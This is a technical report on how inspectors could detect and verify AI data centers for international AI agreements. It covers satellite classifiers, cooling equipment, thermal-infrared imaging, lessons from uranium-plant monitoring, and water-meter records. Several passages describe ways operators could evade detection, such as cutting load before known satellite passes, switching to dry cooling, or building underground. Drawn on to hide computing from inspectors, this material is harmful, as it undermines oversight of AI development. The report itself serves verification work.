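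The Federation doubts that this is practical yet. It suggests that even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find without knowing roughly where they are, and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual". Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, had already trained classifiers on a dataset built from 79 Landsat 8 satellite images. The pixels in those images are mostly 30 metres wide, far too coarse to show a fan.

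The most encouraging result comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. This result is why they are confident that satellites can detect data centers above 10 MW. Parshall also describes data centers of that size as readily detectable, but cites earlier work and adds no new test.

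The 10 MW threshold is uncertain because the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample included, and a perfect score means little without that number. If there were 10 and the classifier found them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. With 30 sites, the lower limit would be about 90%.

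They also give no false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centers. This could be the more important number for a search across a country. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, of which 10 are undeclared AI sites, and a classifier finds all 10 but also flags 1% of the others. Inspectors would receive a list of about 1,010 buildings, and only about one in a hundred would be an undeclared AI site. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would cut the list to about 20. Inspectors could easily cross off declared data centers, but a classifier that recognises data centers in general would still flag the undeclared ones that hold no AI chips.

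Cooling towers are one way to shorten such a list. Koopmanschap and Barten use a US Energy Information Administration survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. A group of cooling towers beside a building that small is therefore unusual, and a small shop or office has few ordinary reasons to shed 10 MW of heat.

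The 3% figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because small buildings almost certainly outnumber large ones by far more than 14 to 1, so most American buildings with a cooling tower must be small. The survey figure includes towers of every kind, and the size and type of the equipment rule out many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the towers of a 10 MW facility as tall units that stand on the ground in rows, unlike the compact packages on some commercial roofs, and say that this class of equipment pays for itself only above about 5 to 10 MW. An inspector should therefore compare the apparent cooling capacity with the size and stated use of the building, and treat the presence of a tower alone as a weak sign.

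A site without cooling towers may still hide an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents will have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. But the buildings at Abilene, each more than ten times as powerful, use air-cooled chillers, and servers that accept warm coolant make dry coolers a realistic choice in most climates. A search program trained mainly on cooling towers could get worse at finding new AI sites as operators move away from evaporative cooling.

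Below 10 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of other buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a few air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Central chillers serve only 3% of American commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of commercial buildings, so an inspector could not pick it out by its cooling equipment.

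## Checking with thermal-infrared images whether a site is running

The cooling equipment outside a building shows how much heat the operator has prepared for, but not whether the machines are on. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha building could support about 2.4 times the computing power that Epoch AI lists, and an ordinary photograph may not show how many of the towers are working.

Thermal-infrared images can help show whether a site is running, because a cooling unit that is shedding heat is usually warmer than an idle one beside it. Thermal infrared is the radiation that objects at everyday temperatures give off, and a sensor on a satellite, aircraft or drone can use it to estimate how warm a surface is. The published evidence suggests that thermal images work well for checking equipment an inspector has already located. They are much worse at measuring how much heat a site sheds,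 and there is little evidence that they can find an unknown site.

### Surface temperature and total heat

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A the area in square metres, T the absolute temperature in kelvin and σ the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The emissivity ε is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) gives an emissivity between 0.85 and 1 for most non-metallic surfaces.

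The ground around a site radiates as well, so a warm surface stands out only by the difference. For small differences in temperature the law becomes

ΔP ≈ 4 × ε × σ × A × T³ × ΔT

A surface at about 300 K (27°C) radiates about 6 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms. One hectare that is 10 K warmer than its surroundings therefore radiates only about 0.6 MW extra. A 100 MW site gives off more than 160 times as much heat.

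In still air, the same hectare might lose another 1 MW by warming the air above it. Nearly all the rest of the 100 MW passes through the cooling equipment and leaves as warm air or water vapour, which a thermal sensor hardly detects. Satellite sensors have to use wavelengths that the atmosphere lets through, mainly between 8 and 14 micrometres, and a gas does not emit radiation at wavelengths it does not absorb. As Zhang and von Hippel explain, a cooling tower's plume shows up in a thermal image only where the vapour has condensed into droplets, which is also the only part visible to the eye. Exhaust from a dry cooler contains no droplets, so the sensor records the fans, fins and casing underneath.

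The type of cooling can therefore affect the image more than the amount of heat does. Each cooling-tower fan at Omaha removes about 15 MW of heat through an opening of 24 square metres, so seven fans, with openings totalling about 170 square metres, could remove 100 MW. Dry coolers need nearly 2,800 square metres of openings for the same heat. If the surfaces at both sites were 10 K warmer than the ground, the site with dry coolers would send about 17 times as much extra radiation towards the satellite. An inspector cannot convert the brightness of a thermal image into megawatts without knowing what equipment is there, and even then the result would be rough.

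### What fits into a pixel

A sensor averages the radiation from all the ground within a pixel. If a warm object covers a fraction f of the pixel and has the same emissivity as the ground around it, then

rise in the pixel's apparent temperature ≈ f × rise of the object

A cooling-tower opening of 100 square metres that is 10 K warmer than its background fills 1% of a pixel 100 metres wide, so it raises the pixel's apparent temperature by 0.1 K. If the pixels are 3.5 metres wide, the same opening covers the area of about eight of them. Pixels along its edge also take in some background, but if the opening is square, at least one pixel lies wholly inside it and shows the full 10 K difference.

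The Landsat 5 and 7 satellites that Zhang and von Hippel considered could distinguish temperatures 0.5 to 1 K apart, and ASTER, an American-Japanese instrument, could distinguish temperatures 0.2 K apart. None of them could have detected a rise of 0.1 K. The sensors on Landsat 8 and 9 have less noise, roughly 0.1 K or better, so such a rise is at the limit of what they can detect.

Ordinary differences between roofs are a bigger problem than noise, because they are far larger than 0.1 K. According to Zhang and von Hippel's formula, two surfaces at the same temperature appear 1 K apart if their emissivities differ by 1.3%. A difference of 0.13% is therefore enough to produce the same 0.1 K contrast as the warm tower opening, and two batches of roofing material could easily differ by more than that.

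Sharp thermal images are hard to take from orbit. Infrared wavelengths of around 10 micrometres are 20 times as long as those of visible light, so a telescope must be 20 times as wide to show the same detail. The British company SatVu, which sells thermal images with a ground resolution of 3.5 metres, partly avoids this problem by using shorter wavelengths. Its HotSat satellites work in the mid-wave infrared, according to the satellite encyclopedia eoPortal. This band runs from about 3 to 5 micrometres, so the telescope can be less than half as wide as one working at 10 micrometres.

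Intelligence agencies may have had similar images for decades. Zhang and von Hippel cite reports that America's KH-12 satellites, first launched in 1992, have a resolution of 10 centimetres in visible light and also carry thermal sensors. If the thermal sensors use the same optics as the visible-light ones, their resolution could be as good as 2 metres.

The commercial supply of thermal-infrared images is recent and has been interrupted. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023 (ESA, *About HotSat-1*). HotSat-2 entered commercial service in June 2026 (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from a third satellite on 7 December. The last column of the table applies the pixel formula to the same 100-square-metre opening.

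| Sensor | Ground resolution | Band (micrometres) | Revisit time | Status | Effect of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS (US weather satellites) | 375 m | 3.7 and 11.5 | At least twice a day | On several satellites since 2011; free images | Less than 0.01 K |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US) | 100 m | 10.6–12.5 | 8 days with both | Launched in 2013 and 2021; free images | 0.1 K |
| ECOSTRESS (NASA) | About 70 m | 8–12.5 | Usually 1 to 5 days, at varying hours | On the International Space Station since 2018; free images | 0.2 K |
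| SDGSAT-1 (China) | 30 m | 8–12.5 | About 11 days | Launched in 2021 | 1.1 K |
| HotSat-2 and 3 (SatVu) | 3.5 m | About 3–5 | Depends on orders and fleet size | Commercial service since June 2026; first HotSat-3 images in December 2026 | 10 K, over about 8 pixels |

SatVu plans to have eight satellites. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports an eventual goal of 20 revisits a day, far more than two satellites can provide.

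A large dry-cooled site is easier to detect than a single opening. If its 2,800 square metres of coolers averaged 10 K above the ground and all lay within one Landsat pixel, that pixel would appear 2.8 K warmer, which the instrument could easily measure. But an analyst might not be able to attribute the warming to computers, because a dark roof in the morning sun can produce a larger rise.

### The evidence from uranium plants

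The most detailed published tests of this method come from nuclear verification. In a gaseous-diffusion plant, compressors pump a uranium gas through a series of porous barriers to enrich it. The compressors use enormous amounts of electricity, more than 90% of which becomes heat. Zhang and von Hippel examined whether commercial satellites could confirm that such plants, and reactors making plutonium for weapons, had shut down.

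Their clearest success was the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which typically drew about 1,000 MW, or 2.6 kW per square metre of its process buildings. Each of the three buildings covered at least 11 hectares, so each roof spanned several pixels even at Landsat 5's resolution of 120 metres. In an image from March 1994, the roofs radiate much more strongly than the land around them. They are less distinct in an image from February 1991, probably because of a stiff wind, but the plumes from the cooling towers show that the plant was running.

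The plant at Lanzhou in China is closer in size to a data center. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that it would draw 86 MW at its final capacity, in a building about 600 metres long and 60 metres wide. A Landsat 5 image from February 1989 showed no heat from it. The plant may have been off, since China had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987. Or the heat may have been too weak for the sensor to detect, since the building was only half a pixel wide. Zhang and von Hippel expected Landsat 7 and ASTER to detect such a plant in most conditions, but they had no images from either to test this.

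The smaller centrifuge plants enrich uranium with about a tenth of the energy that gaseous diffusion uses, and Zhang and von Hippel estimated that they give off 150 to 460 watts of heat per square metre. Landsat 5 images of two of them, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, showed no convincing heat signal, although those plants too may have been idle.

Zhang and von Hippel also applied the reasoning in the pixel example to cooling towers. A tower is detectable if the area of its warm surface times its temperature rise exceeds the area of a pixel times the smallest temperature difference the sensor can distinguish. For one of the reactor towers at Tomsk-7 in Siberia, which could shed 200 to 250 MW of heat, the product was about 10,000 square metres times kelvin. The threshold was 1,600 for ASTER, 2,000 to 4,000 for Landsat 7, and 7,000 to 14,000 for Landsat 5. The opening in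 the example above reaches only 1,000. Other reactors released warm water into lakes and rivers, where thermal images often showed it clearly.

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, analysed the two Portsmouth images in more detail. The roofs were 11 to 12°C warmer than the scene average in 1991 and 18 to 22°C warmer in 1994. Between those dates, the operator had shut down 85 to 90% of the equipment in one of the three buildings. That building's roof was less than 1°C cooler than the warmest of the other roofs in 1991 and about 4°C cooler in 1994.

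Bernstein did not accept this apparent detection, because the image supplier's processing could account for about 2°C of the difference, and uneven wind or a change in a roof's emissivity could account for more. The absolute temperature is more worrying for an inspector, because a building with about nine-tenths of its equipment switched off still appeared almost 18°C warmer than its surroundings. Bernstein notes that even a completely idle building would be much warmer than the background in daytime, because the sun heats a roof more than it heats the ground.

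### Why a data center's roof may stay cool

These results do not apply directly to data centers. Portsmouth's roofs were hot because the uranium gas had to stay above about 70°C, and Bernstein assumed a temperature of 60°C under the ceiling. A data hall is much cooler, and liquid cooling carries most of the heat out of the building through pipes.

Bernstein's model sets the heat that flows up through the roof equal to the heat that the roof loses to the air and by radiation. In simplified form it gives

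roof's rise above the outside air ≈ U × (inside temperature − outside temperature) / (U + h)

U is the heat that passes through each square metre of roof per degree of temperature difference, and h is the heat that each square metre of the outer surface loses per degree. Bernstein's values correspond to about 5 and 15 watts, respectively. If it is 60°C inside and 4°C outside, the roof is 14°C warmer than the outside air. If it is 25°C inside and 10°C outside, the roof is less than 4°C warmer.

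A modern insulated roof might have a U of 0.25 instead of 5. Its surface would be only about a quarter of a degree warmer than the air, however many chips were running below. An AI data center can use more power per square metre than Portsmouth did and still have a cool roof. The inspector therefore has to look instead at the cooling equipment, which may stand beside the building or on top of it.

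### Sun, metal, wind and cloud

Sunlight added 10 to 15°C to the roof temperatures in Bernstein's analysis, and even an idle cooling unit with a dark casing warms up in the sun. Images taken before dawn avoid most of this heating. Landsat's ordinary daytime passes come mid-morning, when roofs have been in the sun for hours. Landsat can also take images at night, although Bernstein points out that analysts then need a daytime image to locate the buildings' outlines.

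Bare metal causes a different error. A shiny roof may have an emissivity of only 0.2, so it radiates little and mostly reflects whatever is above it. If such a roof is at 27°C under a clear night sky that radiates like a surface at −43°C, an analyst who assumed an emissivity near 1 would read its temperature as about −24°C. A painted unit beside it at the same actual temperature could appear 50°C warmer.

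By day, the mid-wave band that SatVu uses can err in the opposite direction and make a roof look warmer than it is. At 4 micrometres, a surface in full sun that reflects 30% of the light sends up about as much reflected sunlight as a surface at 27°C emits, so a bright patch on a metal roof may be a reflection. Bernstein recommends measuring each roof's emissivity during on-site inspections. An inspector without access could instead compare images of the same surface from several nights, since its emissivity should change little between them.

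Wind weakens the signal. Bernstein calculated that a steady wind of 6.7 metres a second would lower the roof temperatures at Portsmouth by about 15°C, and advised discarding images taken in strong wind. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared altogether, so an infrared satellite can't provide the monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather" that SatVu's marketing article *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises.

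Cloud also limits how often an inspector gets a usable image. Bernstein found about 200 Landsat images of Portsmouth from 1988 to 1998 and kept 50, or about five a year, after rejecting those that were cloudy, corrupted or impossible to preview. If a quarter of passes were usable today, Landsat 8 and 9 together would supply about 11 daytime images a year.

Five images a year were enough for a diffusion plant, which takes two to three months to settle into steady production of weapon-grade uranium. A data center would need more frequent images because its load can change within seconds. Zhang and von Hippel noted this problem with centrifuge plants, which may be able to start and stop between two satellite passes. A data center operator who knew the satellite's schedule could likewise reduce the load before each pass, losing some computing time. Flights at irregular hours or more satellites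 would make this harder.

A dry cooler can also stand out more in winter, unless the operator spreads the heat over more units. The liquid leaving a Vera Rubin rack at about 55°C is 55°C warmer than freezing air but only 20°C warmer than the air on a 35°C day.

Comparing identical machines in the same image is the most reliable method. They share the same weather, and probably the same paint, so a cooling unit that is 10°C warmer than its neighbours on several calm nights is very likely working. If all the units are equally warm, the inspector learns less about the load, because many operators run every fan slowly instead of half of them fast.

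### Images of bitcoin mines and data centers

SatVu's best-known image of this kind shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu released it on 17 December 2025, but the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says HotSat-1 probably took it in 2023. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms owns a 700 MW one in the town. SatVu says the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct thermal signatures that show which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

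The claim is plausible for an image with 3.5-metre pixels, but SatVu has an interest in making it and did not publish the operator's records for comparison. The image is also an easy case, since the mine is enormous and no one was hiding it. An air-cooled chiller is typically about 2.5 metres wide, less than one pixel, so neighbouring units in a tight row blend together. At this resolution an analyst could probably tell a working row from an idle one, but could not always distinguish the machines within it.

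SatVu also says that its images can show when a new data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. It markets this to investors who want to check on construction. The claim makes physical sense, because cooling units that turn warm after months of being cold are good evidence of a start. But SatVu's article gives no success rate and no example of SatVu predicting a start that the operator later confirmed.

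One of SatVu's first HotSat-2 images can be compared with a dated announcement about a site's operation, though the site is a refinery, not a data center. *First light, real insight* (SatVu, 2026) reports that the satellite photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude. The other images in the release showed a refinery complex in India and a gas plant in Australia. Refineries are easier targets than data centers because their furnaces and other equipment are far hotter than any cooling loop for computers.

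The clearest published example from a data center is in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) by SynMax, a company that sells data on energy projects. On 9 March 2026, SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over a site in Vineland, New Jersey. A database listed the site's first unit, which has a capacity of 50 MW and was built for the cloud company Nebius, as operating since October 2025. All of its rooftop cooling units were in place, but they were uniformly cold in the thermal images, and SynMax concluded that the 50 MW unit was not running.

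An ordinary satellite image would have shown a finished building with a full set of coolers, and the method in the previous section would have put its computing load at tens of megawatts. The drone images showed that every cooler on the roof was cold. This was again a vendor's report on its own product, without confirmation from the operator. It is still fairly convincing, because a 50 MW hall at full load could hardly leave every cooler cold in early March, although a hall running a few racks for testing might.

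Drones can fly low enough to show individual fans, and their pilots can choose what time to take the images. If a state bars drones from its airspace, inspectors have to rely on satellites.

Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts and students studied nuclear sites by combining thermal images from the HotSat-1 satellite with ordinary images and public information. They concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. They already knew where the reactor was and what it was for, and they had no automatic method for deciding whether such a site was active. In an email to Payload (2026), SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, also described thermal imagery as complementary to other kinds.

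If a site burns its own fuel, its exhaust is a separate way to check whether it is running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA satellite instrument detected pollution from the gas power plant that supplies Colossus 2, a data center that draws nearly 1,000 MW.

### The dispute about heat islands

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported paper, seems to suggest that data centers are much easier to detect by their heat than the pixel calculation implies. It found that land surface temperatures rose by an average of 2.07°C when data centers began operating, with rises ranging from 0.3°C to 9.1°C (about 16°F). It also reported a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away, and some effect up to 10 kilometres.

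The study used data from NASA's MODIS sensors for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid. It started with the 8,472 data centers outside dense cities in a database of more than 11,000. Removing outliers and problematic records left more than 6,700 data points. The temperature change at each site was the temperature in the months around the start of operation minus the average for the preceding five years. The study had no comparison group of other buildings, such as warehouses built in the same years.

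The main objection is that the measured warming came from construction. A roof or car park in the sun is much hotter than the grass it replaced, whatever happens inside the building. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the data-center research firm Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone could account for the warming. Judge adds that most of the sites were relatively small, around 10 to 20 MW, and older than the AI boom.

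The writer Andy Masley quantified the objection in a blog post. If buildings and roads are 20°C warmer than grass, they need to cover only 25,000 square metres of a 500-metre pixel to raise its average by 2°C. A rise of 9°C takes 112,500 square metres, which a large campus could cover. Masley also calculated that 100 MW of waste heat, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, comes to about 12.5 watts per square metre. Warming the ground by the reported 1.5°C would take at least 15 watts per square metre, even if no heat rose into the sky or blew away. Masley assumes that 2 to 5% of the heat would reach the ground and concludes that waste heat could explain only 1 to 3% of the warming.

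The claim about longer distances is even harder to defend. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres covers about 64 square kilometres. Keeping it 1°C warmer would take about 640 MW, all delivered to the ground, even with Masley's lowest figure for heat loss from the ground, 10 watts per square metre per degree. A 20 MW data center could supply at most 3% of that. Its dry coolers would not show up directly either. They have about 560 square metres of openings, which at 10 K above the background would raise a 500-metre pixel by 0.02 K, a hundredth of the reported average.

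As Masley concedes, the objection does not explain why the temperature jumps in the month when operations begin, since land clearing and construction take place earlier. A slow change over several years does not explain the jump either, because Marinoni and colleagues found nearly the same rise, 2.03°C, when they compared it with only the preceding 12 months. But waste heat does not explain it well, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. Masley suspects that the recorded opening dates are unreliable. Comparing data centers with warehouses and measuring lost vegetation separately would help settle the cause. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* shows that satellites can measure this loss.

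Waste heat is therefore very unlikely to have caused most of the reported warming. An inspector who treated a 2°C rise on a coarse temperature map as a sign of hidden computing would flag new buildings and car parks.

### Whether heat alone has exposed a hidden site

Some proposals for AI agreements are more optimistic about infrared than this evidence justifies. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call it "particularly promising" for concealed data centers and suggest that it could reveal large ones, because the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask. They do not cite a trial in which anyone found a concealed data center this way.

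Wasil and colleagues are right that the heat is unavoidable, but an overhead sensor detects warm surfaces, and the chips are under a roof. If the coolers stand in the open, an ordinary image already shows them, and a thermal image also shows whether they are working. If the coolers are not in the open, the thermal signal depends on where the heat comes out and how far it has spread by then. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, listing underground sites and heat pumped into large bodies of water as ways to evade remote sensing.

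Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring under an agreement may have to include fairly small data centers, because several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. If the chips were H100s, the servers at one such site would draw about 6 MW. Dry coolers for that much heat would have roughly 170 square metres of openings. If the openings were 10 K warmer than the background, they would raise a Landsat pixel by 0.17 K, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between roofs. In a HotSat image, the same coolers would cover about 14 pixels, which an analyst could notice, but the cooling equipment of a cold store or a large hospital would cover about as many.

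No published trial appears to have found an unknown data center by its heat alone. In the cases above, the analysts knew where the site was and mostly had a good idea of what it contained. In a separate report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants Are Not Operating*, Zhang and von Hippel limited their conclusion about diffusion plants to cases without "significant concealment efforts". Intelligence agencies may have better results that they haven't published.

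A fair trial would give analysts thermal images of a large area without any addresses, and count their false alarms as well as the data centers they found. Even if the analysts did well, the number of images needed would be a practical obstacle. SatVu says one of its scenes covers 16 square kilometres, so surveying a million square kilometres once would take 62,500 scenes, ideally all taken on clear, calm nights. With the present satellites, it makes more sense to pick a few dozen suspicious sites from ordinary images or electricity records, then take repeated thermal images of their cooling equipment at night.

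## Checking water use, vapour, discharge and noise

If images are not enough, an inspector can check the water utility's meter records, discharge to the sewer or river, and noise at the site's fence. The water data are the most useful for measuring heat, because each litre that evaporates absorbs a known amount.

### Water per kilowatt-hour

Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million joules, so a cooling tower that shed all its heat by evaporation would use 1.5 litres of water per kWh of heat.

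Operators publish a slightly different number, water usage effectiveness (WUE), which is litres of water per kWh of IT energy. If a site with a PUE of 1.4 removed all its heat by evaporating water, its WUE would be 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 litres per kWh.

Most published figures are much lower. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* compiled or estimated figures for the American sites of 12 large operators in 2024, ranging from 0.06 to 1.36. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (2026) cites the 0.12 that Amazon reported for 2025 and gives 1.15 for Google. These company averages mix sites that evaporate water all year with sites that rarely do. Equinix, which rents out data center space, also gives a separate average for its sites with evaporative cooling. In 2024 it was 1.55, compared with 0.95 across all its sites. If the sites with evaporative cooling have a PUE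 of about 1.4, evaporation removed roughly three quarters of their heat, and the rest warmed the air directly.

Definitions of water use differ too. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, while consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Equinix's *Natural resources* page gives 5,440 million litres withdrawn and 4,180 million consumed, so an inspector who mistook withdrawal for consumption would overstate consumption by 30%. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an Amazon-funded review of the 20 largest operators, finds that companies almost never make clear how they count reclaimed wastewater. This water may come from a different supplier, in which case the drinking-water utility has no record of it.

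### What blowdown adds

Salts stay behind when water evaporates. To stop them building up, operators drain some of the salty water, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10*, a guide to running cooling towers, gives the balance:

make-up water = evaporation + blowdown + drift

Make-up is the fresh water the tower takes in, and drift is the small amount that escapes as droplets. Engineers call the ratio of make-up to blowdown the cycles of concentration, C. If drift is negligible,

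make-up water = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

Many towers run at two to four cycles, according to the guide. A tower that evaporates 1.5 litres per kWh takes in 3 litres at two cycles and 2 litres at four, so a supply meter alone leaves much uncertainty.

With a second meter on the drain, an inspector can subtract the drain flow from the supply flow to find roughly how much water evaporated. Some utilities may already have these readings, because the U.S. Department of Energy advises operators to ask for a discount on sewer charges for evaporated water, which they can document with the two meters. An inspector on site can check the meters by measuring how well the water conducts electricity, which depends on its salt content. If the drained water, or blowdown, is four times as conductive as the supply, the supply flow should be about four times the drain flow. A different ratio points to a leak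 or an unmetered pipe.

Discharge figures can change a heat estimate considerably. The large new data center in the first section has a peak supply of 8 million gallons of water a day reserved for it, and evaporating all of that would remove about 840 MW of heat. But *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* puts the site's wastewater allocation at 4 million gallons a day. If the site used both allocations in full, only half the water would evaporate, and the estimate would fall to 420 MW.

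The same study finds that data centers typically consume 70 to 90% of the water they withdraw, compared with 5 to 15% for homes, about 10% for offices and around 20% for factories. A supposed warehouse that returns only a quarter of its water to the sewer may therefore be a data center, but it could also be a drinks factory, which ships water away in bottles, or a plant nursery, which pours it on the ground.

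### Estimating heat from Meta's water use

Meta publishes both the electricity and the water use of its individual sites, which makes it possible to test how well water predicts heat. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives withdrawals for each site in 2024, and its data centers as a whole consumed 72% of what they withdrew. If all of that water evaporated for cooling, then

heat removed = water withdrawn × 0.72 / 1.5 litres per kWh

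The site in Altoona, Iowa, withdrew 242 million litres of water. From that, the formula gives 116 million kWh, an average of 13 MW over the year. Meta's electricity figure for Altoona works out to an average of 180 MW, nearly 14 times as much.

| Meta site | Water withdrawn in 2024 (million litres) | Heat estimated from water (MW) | Average electrical power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clonee, Ireland | 571 | 31 | 123 |
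| Prineville, Oregon | 328 | 18 | 197 |
| Altoona, Iowa | 242 | 13 | 180 |
| Forest City, North Carolina | 16 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Mesa, Arizona | 57 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The estimates for the sites Meta owns are too low by factors of about 4 to 70, except at Mesa and Kansas City, which both first appear in the 2024 figures. The Mesa estimate is slightly too high, probably because a new site with few servers uses much of its water for things other than cooling servers. Changes in water use over time are no more reliable. For example, Forest City's water use fell by 71% in 2024 while its electricity use rose by 6%.

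Water use therefore gives a rough minimum for the heat a site removes, because dry equipment beside the cooling towers could be removing more. This works only at sites that evaporate a lot of water.

Even the minimum can be wrong where operators use evaporation to cool the incoming air. Suppose the outside air is at 40°C, evaporation cools it to 25°C, and the servers then warm it to 37°C. Evaporation removes 15 degrees' worth of heat from the air but the servers add only 12, so the site uses about 1.9 litres per kWh instead of 1.5.

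### Daily and monthly readings

The timing of a site's water use could be more useful to an inspector than the annual total, because at many sites evaporation assists dry cooling only in hot weather. Microsoft says that its direct evaporative systems start to use water when the temperature exceeds 29.4°C. Its data centers typically need water for 10% of the year in a climate like Virginia's, but up to 40% in the hottest places, such as Phoenix (Microsoft (2026)).

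Water use therefore peaks sharply in summer. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that a data center's highest daily use is 3 to 10 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for a utility's other customers combined. One Iowa utility lists its largest customers in public monthly reports. One of them, a data center, used 4.3 times its average in its peak month. It was the utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025, even though it used little water in the cooler months.

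An inspector with daily readings of water use could plot them against the outdoor temperature. If water use jumps whenever the temperature rises past a certain point, on weekends as well as working days, the site is probably cooling something that runs all the time. A large cold store could produce a similar pattern.

The amount a utility has promised to supply is a poor substitute for meter readings. According to the same study, a data center with 100 MW of IT power and evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. Evaporating that much water would remove 53 to 263 MW of heat. Operators often reserve extra water for heat waves and future growth.

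### Sealed loops and dry coolers

Some of the newest AI data centers use almost no water for cooling. One is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which Microsoft was finishing in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Liquid carries heat from the chips through a closed loop that the builders fill once. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* reports that 172 fans, each about 6 metres across, blow air over cooling fins along the outside of the building. More than 90% of the site's capacity needs no water after the first fill. The rest is for ordinary servers and is cooled with outside air, switching to water only in extreme heat.

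Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2026 that the company's newest AI data centers use about as much water in a year as one restaurant (Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually* (2026)). Microsoft is describing its own product, but the physics supports the claim, since neither a sealed loop nor a dry cooler evaporates water.

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a large AI data center in Wisconsin that expects to use an average of 23,000 gallons (87,000 litres) of water a day. Even if all of that water evaporated, it would remove only 2.4 MW of heat. The site needs cooling water for at most 480 hours a year, and only for its non-AI servers.

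Filling the loop takes a lot of water at once, but it happens during construction, when other work also needs water. Meta withdrew 1,019 million litres for data center construction in 2024, about a quarter of what its data centers withdrew for operation.

An operator who gives up evaporative cooling uses more electricity, but not much more. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* reports that in Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data center had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than its evaporatively cooled one. Someone hiding a site from the water utility would probably accept that increase.

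Dry cooling is harder in hot deserts. Mokkapati and Das (2026), in *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?*, modelled a 10 MW data center in 12 American cities. In Phoenix and Las Vegas, dry coolers could not supply liquid at 41.7°C in the hot weather that engineers design for. Mokkapati works for a maker of cooling equipment, but the result agrees with NVIDIA's warning that a site in Arizona may need chillers in the hottest conditions. An inspector should therefore look for chillers at a Phoenix site that lacks a large water supply.

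A site without a large water supply can still hide an AI data center, in a desert or elsewhere. But the lack of one can show that an analyst has mistaken dry cooling equipment for cooling towers. Epoch AI's mistaken figure of 1.5 gigawatts for Fairwater would have meant evaporating about 54 million litres (14 million gallons) of water a day. A utility's meter readings would have ruled that out at once.

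### When a vapour plume is visible

A visible plume forms when the warm, damp air from a cooling tower mixes with colder air and some of the vapour condenses. Cold air can hold much less vapour than warm air, so whether a plume forms depends largely on the weather.

Suppose a tower releases saturated air at 30°C, which holds about 30 grams of vapour per cubic metre. On a damp day at 5°C, the outside air holds about 5 grams. An equal mixture is at about 17.5°C and contains nearly 18 grams, but air at that temperature can hold only 15. The excess condenses into a white plume. On a dry day at 35°C, the mixture stays well below its limit, so no plume forms.

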